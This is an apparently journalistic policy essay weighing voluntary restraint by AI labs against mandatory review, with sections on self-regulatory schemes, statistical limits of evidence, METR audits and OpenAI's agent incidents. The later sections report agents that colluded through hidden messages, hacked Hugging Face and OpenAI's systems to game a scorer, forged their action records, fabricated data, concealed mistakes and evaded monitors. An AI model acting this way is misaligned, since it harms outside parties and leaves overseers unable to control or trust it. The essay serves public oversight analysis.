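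Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of the plan, including a promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) pointed out that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait and that even a short one helps. Still, if the company thinks a safe rule would require a wait at least four times as long as the one it has chosen, its restraint is hard to cite as proof that no rule is needed.

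In the same essay, Amodei also argues for voluntary action. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company's good practice spreads because recruits, customers and journalists start to expect it from other companies. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take far more interest in it. He considers such effects very strong but not sufficient, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

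### Self-interest and regulatory capture

A company's request for regulation is most persuasive when the regulation would hurt it. Amodei asked for a power to halt training, which investors had obvious reasons to dislike, less than two weeks after Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Some employees have given up more. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Coxon had no competitive advantage to gain, and the statement also contradicts the claim that the labs are restraining themselves.

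Rules can also help a large company if they hurt its smaller rivals more. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

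Amodei replied more fully in August 2026, writing that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026). His claim can be checked against a draft bill circulating in Congress, which Sacks attacked in October and said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing gets cheaper, so startups will later be able to afford training runs above this fixed threshold, which only a few giants can afford today.

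That is a real flaw, but Congress could fix it by raising the threshold as the frontier moves. Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies, which is a much narrower complaint than his original one. But a higher threshold would not remove every advantage to Anthropic. Amodei's fifth provision would slow companies that are catching up as well as those in front. He wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so whoever led when the limit took effect would be harder to overtake. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wants the law for that reason, and a company with a selfish motive can still be right about the danger, but it does mean that legislators need evidence other than the company's word.

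Sacks had another answer in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He told the frontier companies to go ahead with one and stop pretending they needed permission, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline the companies. Anthropic can delay its own models without a statute, but it cannot delay anyone else's, which is why Amodei wanted a law.

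Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, doubts the companies for a different reason. In a post that Axios quoted, Bores described a long history of technology companies "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores gave the example of OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly, and that the lack of one was "the big issue". Such a policy wouldn't resolve Bores's objection, because a company can write its own reporting policy and still lobby against outside audits.

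The details of what each company supports are therefore better evidence than its general statements. OpenAI's June proposal for federal law would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. How much the requirement constrained developers would then depend largely on CAISI's staffing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for mandatory review, but only Anthropic's version would let the government overrule the company. That version has so far found little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

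### Whether an agency would choose better

The fact that a company controls a decision does not by itself justify giving that decision to an agency, because the agency might choose worse. AEI, a conservative think tank, predicted that mandatory government vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. Tech Policy Press was scornful of leaving such decisions to chief executives, but it thought that a federal review staffed from the intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry "would not be any better".

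Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block a model, but it regards the suspension of Fable 5 as a mistake. It warned that if the government made it a rule across the industry to recall a model over a single narrow jailbreak, the rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

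## The case for industry rules under government supervision

Anthropic's staff recognised the danger in Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, without any regulator telling them to hold the models back. This is good evidence that private experts can judge whether a model is dangerous, but weaker evidence that every company will always act on that judgement. Some people conclude that the law should leave the technical work in private hands but make sure it is done properly. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control.

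In supervised self-regulation, private bodies write or check the rules, and a government authorises and oversees those bodies. Its supporters disagree about whether companies should have to take part and whether one body should set the rules or several should compete.

### Ball's licensed private regulators

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, worked out the competitive version in detail in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He proposed that a legislature set up a commission to license private regulators. Applicants would have to show technical competence and independence from the industry. Each licensed regulator would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a regulator and apply for a certificate, and the regulator would audit the developer once a year.

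In return, the developer would get a "safe harbor" from tort liability, meaning it would not have to compensate people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its model. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty bank accounts, the victims could not sue the company. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if its regulator withdrew the certificate. The commission would audit the regulators and could cancel the licence of any that ignored violations.

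Ball took much of this from "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Like Ball, they wanted the government to license several private regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. But they would make every company choose a regulator, while Ball would let a company decline and stay under ordinary liability law. Ball wanted to use that choice to test whether lawsuits already discipline developers well enough, as some people think.

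Ball doubted that lawsuits would work well. Liability often depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable to a company that sells it. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards, on whatever questions the early cases raised. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thought AI developers should have similar protection if they met a higher standard of care. He was open to weaker protection, such as a safe harbor only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage.

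Nobody could block a release under this scheme. A company that lost its certificate could still sell the model, but it would face any lawsuits without the safe harbor. Even so, the scheme would not depend on several premises of the redundancy inference. Regular audits would cover a certified company's general practices, so the public would not have to assume that the cases in the news are typical. The incentive to join would come from a law already in force, so it would remain when legislators lost interest in new rules. But companies under competitive pressure would still have to choose to join, and they would do so only if the safe harbor was worth more to them than the time and money certification required. A foreign developer that faced little legal risk in American courts would not have much reason to join.

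The safe harbor suits a case like Mythos, where the worry was misuse. It would not have helped OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, because Ball left companies liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes its test environment and starts defrauding people. He also wanted to regulate companies rather than individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. An auditor could therefore have examined OpenAI's internal testing before the break-in.

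### The stockbrokers' model

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Thomas (2026) proposed requiring AI companies to join a single body, just as American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, oversees them. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or expel it permanently. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

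For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, perhaps based on computing power, revenue or research spending, to join a self-regulator. Thomas suggested using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that already included every major frontier developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members' fees would pay for the work. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to private bodies.

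Thomas gave the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before releasing the model. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer released the model without finishing the process, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could also have the power to sue if the Forum failed to act.

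This is mandatory review, even though most of the reviewers would be private. Supporting it means giving up the inference that voluntary restraint makes mandatory review unnecessary, but not the argument that companies know their models best. The scheme could work even if companies would drop their restraint under competition, because rivals would have to run the same tests. It could also work if they had held back only for fear of legislation, because the legislation would now exist. The Forum would also see results from models that get no news coverage. It is less certain that the scheme would cover foreign developers, since Thomas did not explain how the rules would bind a company outside the United States.

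A law would also remove a legal risk that voluntary agreements carry, since competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law. Thomas pointed out that FINRA can coordinate standards among more than 3,000 competing firms without that risk because Congress wrote the arrangement into statute.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models. The scheme would be voluntary at first but could become compulsory. The body would have federal oversight, mostly industry funding, and a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangers such as skill at cyberattacks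 and attempts to get round safety controls. At first it would develop the tests in consultation with the developers, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Developers would begin by voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Hassabis thought that the body could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

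In the voluntary stage nobody could block a release, and the scheme would depend on developers continuing to show restraint under competition, as the current arrangements do. In the compulsory stage the body could keep a model off the American market, so it would no longer need developers' goodwill. The body would still miss some models, because, as *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) noted, a foreign government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never need American customers.

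The proposal's weak point is the move from a voluntary to a mandatory system. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the industry that it needed "a clear and precise roadmap" for that move. Hassabis gave a condition for it but no deadline, and he did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Companies that disliked the mandatory stage could keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

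### The companies' own authority

The idea was popular at first. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described rough agreement among Hassabis, Altman and Amodei that outsiders should test frontier models before release. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for such a body under the SEC.

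The federal version then stalled. 李 attributed this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

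On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By later that month, the three companies planned to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not decided what enforcement powers it would have or whether it would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments.

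Certified auditors would be useful for the outside audits in the White House accord, which the three companies signed days later. But without a government supervisor, the authority would be ordinary self-regulation, because its founders would write the rules and other companies could ignore them. Like the argument that mandatory review is unnecessary, it would depend on restraint lasting under competition and spreading to other developers.

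Thomas had called supervised self-regulation the most politically viable way to regulate AI, because safety advocates would get binding rules and companies would help write them. The events of the summer count against that, since several of the biggest AI companies and a cabinet member supported the plan, but opposition from two other chief executives was apparently enough to stop it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, so a federal version may still return.

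### Lenient regulators

If developers can choose their regulator, regulators may compete by being lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposed that if the commission cancelled a regulator's licence, every company certified by that regulator would lose its safe harbor, including those that had done nothing wrong. Each company would then have a reason to avoid regulators with a reputation for being lax.

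Thomas objected that Ball also wanted small regulators for specialised parts of the industry. A regulator with few members would create little of this peer pressure. The minimum membership Thomas suggested would help, but it could make a regulator too large to shut down easily. There are only a few frontier developers, so cancelling a popular regulator's licence could expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate to do that, and the companies would know it. Anthropic's proposed system for assigning evaluators to companies would address the problem more directly, but it would also remove much of the competition Ball wanted.

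A single compulsory body can be lenient even though it has no lenient rivals. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay them. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than following the rules. Kahn also cited an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. An AI regulator might need its power to block a release only once every few years, so a habit of not using its powers would be a serious fault.

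Thomas replied that the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives and consistently found that the gains in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risk of capture. Scandals have also led to reforms. After researchers found in 1994 that dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, the SEC required seats for the public on governing boards. Because membership is compulsory, a company also can't take its fees to a friendlier regulator. But an AI body might have only a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker and each with a seat on the board. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent, and an AI body would need that rule even more.

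### Outsiders and newcomers

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of using safety as cover for a "cartel". He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Thomas thought rules would do little to keep newcomers out, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build. That addresses the cost of compliance, but a company that could afford to comply could still object to rules its competitors had written. Thomas's scheme would give such a company some protection through public comment and an agency with a veto. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned would have no government agency to hear an appeal.

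The wider public has a similar complaint. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objected that a handful of executives and officials were making the important decisions in private, with no political accountability. Austin also cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. A supervised body could meet part of this objection by publishing its rules and giving outsiders seats on its board.

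### The shortage of evaluators

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Ball suggested making evaluators sell those shares, keeping people who had recently left the industry off regulators' boards, and limiting the share of staff with an industry background. Each rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates. The list of possible scientific advisers for the companies' authority illustrates the problem, since it included Paul Christiano, who, according to 李, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises CAISI, the government's testing centre.

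A government agency would have to recruit from the same pool of experts, usually for less pay. Kahn reported that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Thomas argued that industry fees would let a self-regulator pay market salaries, and that companies could lend it staff to help write the audit rules. This would bring in expertise but also make the regulator more dependent on its members. The shortage of experts is a bigger problem for Ball's scheme than for a single regulator, because each of several competing regulators would need its own.

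Ball expected AI to make up some of the difference by writing new tests and monitoring companies automatically. But GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, so a regulator that relied on such tools would still need people who could tell when the tools were failing.

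## How much a few withheld models can show

The argument that voluntary restraint shows mandatory review is unnecessary rests first on the premise that the known cases of restraint are a fair sample of what developers do with dangerous models. Even if nobody had selected these cases, there are so few that they would be consistent with a wide range of developer behavior. The companies also largely decide which cases the public hears about.

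### The rule of three

Surgeons face the first problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave a rule of thumb for it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred operations without a death are therefore strong evidence against a death rate above 1%, but are compatible with a rate of 0.5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

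If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small n, 3/n is too high, and the exact formula is better.

| Trials without a failure | Shortcut (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
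|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |

For AI, a trial is an occasion when a company had a model too dangerous to release as it stood, and a failure is releasing it anyway. Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra count as three trials without a failure. GPT-2 is excluded because it was probably harmless. Three such trials can't rule out a developer that releases dangerous models 63% of the time, though that figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. A developer that decided each release by tossing a coin would have a one in eight chance of producing the same record.

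Even three trials may be too many to count, because the rule assumes that they are independent. OpenAI made two of the three decisions within eight weeks of each other, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, when it had unusual reason to be careful. If OpenAI was wrong to sell GPT-5.5 so widely, that decision counts as a failure, and one failure in four trials raises the upper bound to 75%.

The opposite objection is that such bounds are too pessimistic because they leave out everything else people know about the companies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to the rule in general. It advises statisticians to be "candid" rather than "conservative" by starting from what they already believe and updating on the new evidence, which Bayesian statistics lets them do.

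### Cases that nobody announces

Suppose every AI lab is either reliable, holding back a dangerous model 95% of the time, or unreliable, holding one back 50% of the time. The probability of holding back three in a row is 0.95³, or about 86%, if the labs are reliable, and 0.5³, or 12.5%, if they are not. Three cases would then be respectable evidence, favouring reliability by about 7 to 1. Someone who began 50% confident that the labs are reliable should now be 87% confident, and someone who began at 20% should rise to 63%.

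But the calculation assumes that outsiders would also have heard about the failures. If companies instead announce only their restraints, and a dangerous release looks like any other product launch, then every case outsiders hear about is a restraint, whichever kind of lab it came from. If outsiders also can't learn anything from the number of announcements, the ratio falls from 7:1 to 1:1, and the announcements should not change their beliefs.

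The number of announcements could be informative, since reliable labs would withhold nearly twice as many models as unreliable labs from the same number of dangerous ones. But outsiders would need to know how many dangerous models there had been. If the three restraints came with one hidden release of a dangerous model, the full record would slightly favour the view that the labs are unreliable, by about 1.5 to 1. With three hidden releases, it would favour that view by about 146 to 1.

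Disclosure is probably partial. If every restraint became public but only half of the dangerous releases did, three restraints and no known failures would favour reliability by about 3 to 1. Some bad releases become known because they cause harm. Others go unnoticed because a decision with a one-in-twenty risk of disaster usually turns out fine, and then looks like good judgement from outside.

The selection effect can also hide good behaviour. A company may shelve a model without telling anyone, perhaps to keep its plans from rivals, and in the summer Anthropic paused some training for weeks before the public knew. Companies can fairly object that outsiders miss some of their restraint, but nobody can estimate from this how much restraint goes unseen, or how it compares with the number of unseen failures.

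### The least careful developer

Even reliable evidence about the typical developer would not show how safe the public is, because one developer can be enough to release a dangerous capability. Suppose ten developers each independently have a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases the capability. That chance would fall to 5% only if each developer had about a 99.5% chance of holding back.

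The average can be misleading. If nine developers hold back 99% of the time and the tenth only half the time, the average is still about 94%, but the chance of at least one release is 54%. If the nine careful developers always held back, that chance would still be 50%. More evidence that Anthropic is careful would therefore be of little use in estimating the overall risk if another company of similar ability is careless.

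The careless company may have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a group of well-meaning people who each judge whether an action would do more good than harm. If any of them can act alone, the action happens whenever the most optimistic member approves. The group therefore acts too often, even if nobody's judgement is biased. On one reading, OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic had restricted Mythos was such a case.

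The 40% figure depends on the developers' decisions being independent, which they aren't entirely. Companies hire each other's researchers, run some of the same tests and watch what their rivals do. If their judgements always agreed, the chance of a release would be 5%, the same as for a single developer, but all ten would make any mistake together. The figure is also the chance of a release, which need not lead to disaster, since a company that keeps a model on its own servers can still withdraw it.

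### The White House and Seoul commitments

A fairer approach would be to choose a fixed list of companies and ask the same questions about each, whether or not it had anything good to report. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this for 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Fifteen of the companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple signed the following year. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do.

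The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the best-known cases of restraint, are not typical of those that made the promises. Forum members also fell short, since Meta scored 67% and OpenAI lacked evidence for five of the 30 indicators, though a defender of voluntary restraint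 could argue that frontier developers matter most and that they did best.

Performance also varied between promises, and companies seem to have kept those that helped their business more often than the others. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute partly to market forces, since these reports also serve as advertising. On protecting weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above 67%, the average can't be that high.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government. The researchers credited only Google and Inflection with giving their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

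A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its word, which does not prove that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Some may have kept their security measures secret because publishing them would help thieves. However, at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scores also measure general practice, not what a company would do if it had a dangerous model scheduled for launch. Wang and colleagues thought the main flaw was in the commitments themselves, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

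At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it, because the company usually decides for itself whether a model has reached an intolerable level of risk.

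### Anthropic's thresholds and METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been able to check some of those decisions at Anthropic. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers the danger that AI will automate AI research and so make progress too fast to control. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

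Anthropic's next report came out in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic considered that more likely too high than too low, but a factor above two still seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close to two the company thought the factor might be.

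In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

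It is unclear how much this shows. METR found no hidden catastrophe, and Anthropic had invited the reviewers who disagreed with it. But whether a company restrains itself can depend on this kind of borderline judgement. Without METR, outsiders would have had only the public version of the August report.

METR's larger study, published the same day, took far more work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though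 they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI progress could make the danger worse. METR could also state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic because METR has no models to sell, but METR could do the assessment because Anthropic chose to allow it.

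The terms had been stricter shortly before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It also gave up the veto, keeping only a right to narrow redactions.

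Reviewers can correct a company's reading of evidence it already has, but the company may also fail to notice a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, cites Anthropic's admission that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Restraint can't protect anyone from a danger the developer hasn't noticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz credited the company for volunteering alarming facts. He was somewhat reassured, as long as Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

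### OpenAI's warnings and the agent incidents

The events before the break-in at Hugging Face show that a company can be warned about a risk and decide not to stop before outsiders hear about it. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

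OpenAI also had technical warnings, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), which summarises the company's own report on the incident. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages, and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the agents' message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.

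In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

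According to Sabin, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI answered that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is a fair defence for the staff on call in June, who may have seen many false alarms, but it is less convincing for the executives, who had received an explicit warning about monitoring. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a spokesperson said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, had slowed some of its research and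 needed to improve faster.

In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may not have concealed anything, since a company can take months to discover what its agents did. But in August, when OpenAI won praise for pausing, the Australian government still did not know about the breach, which anyone judging the company's record would have wanted to consider.

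杨 lists other, less dramatic incidents in which agents covered up their own mistakes, invented data, tried to message other chatbots and put files on the public internet without permission. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems. OpenAI's longer list might mean that its models behave worse, or that the company looks harder or publishes more. Counts of admitted failures, like counts of announced restraints, depend on how candid the company is.

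Outsiders therefore rely heavily on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. If the researchers are right, one of the few ways hidden cases become public is now more restricted. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to outsiders.

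### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited independent researchers to examine the break-in, though no law required it to. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at the company. OpenAI had planned on two days, but it asked them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and called the company "very forthcoming".

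OpenAI also limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July. They could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the affair, so the missed warnings in May and the executives' replies were largely outside their remit. They could describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and could not vouch for its claims.

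Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they wrote that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's invitation always have this problem, because the company can decline to invite them again.

The agents also made the work harder. They had studied how to forge records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small forgeries. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require investigators to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts,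 interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### Models that stay inside the company

Even a perfect record of withholding releases would not show what companies do with the models they keep. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an "internal-only research model".

Companies also use internal models to help build their successors. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that the acceleration shows up only if you count the stronger models that companies have not released. A company that withholds a model from the public can therefore still gain much of its value, and take many of its risks, by using it for research.

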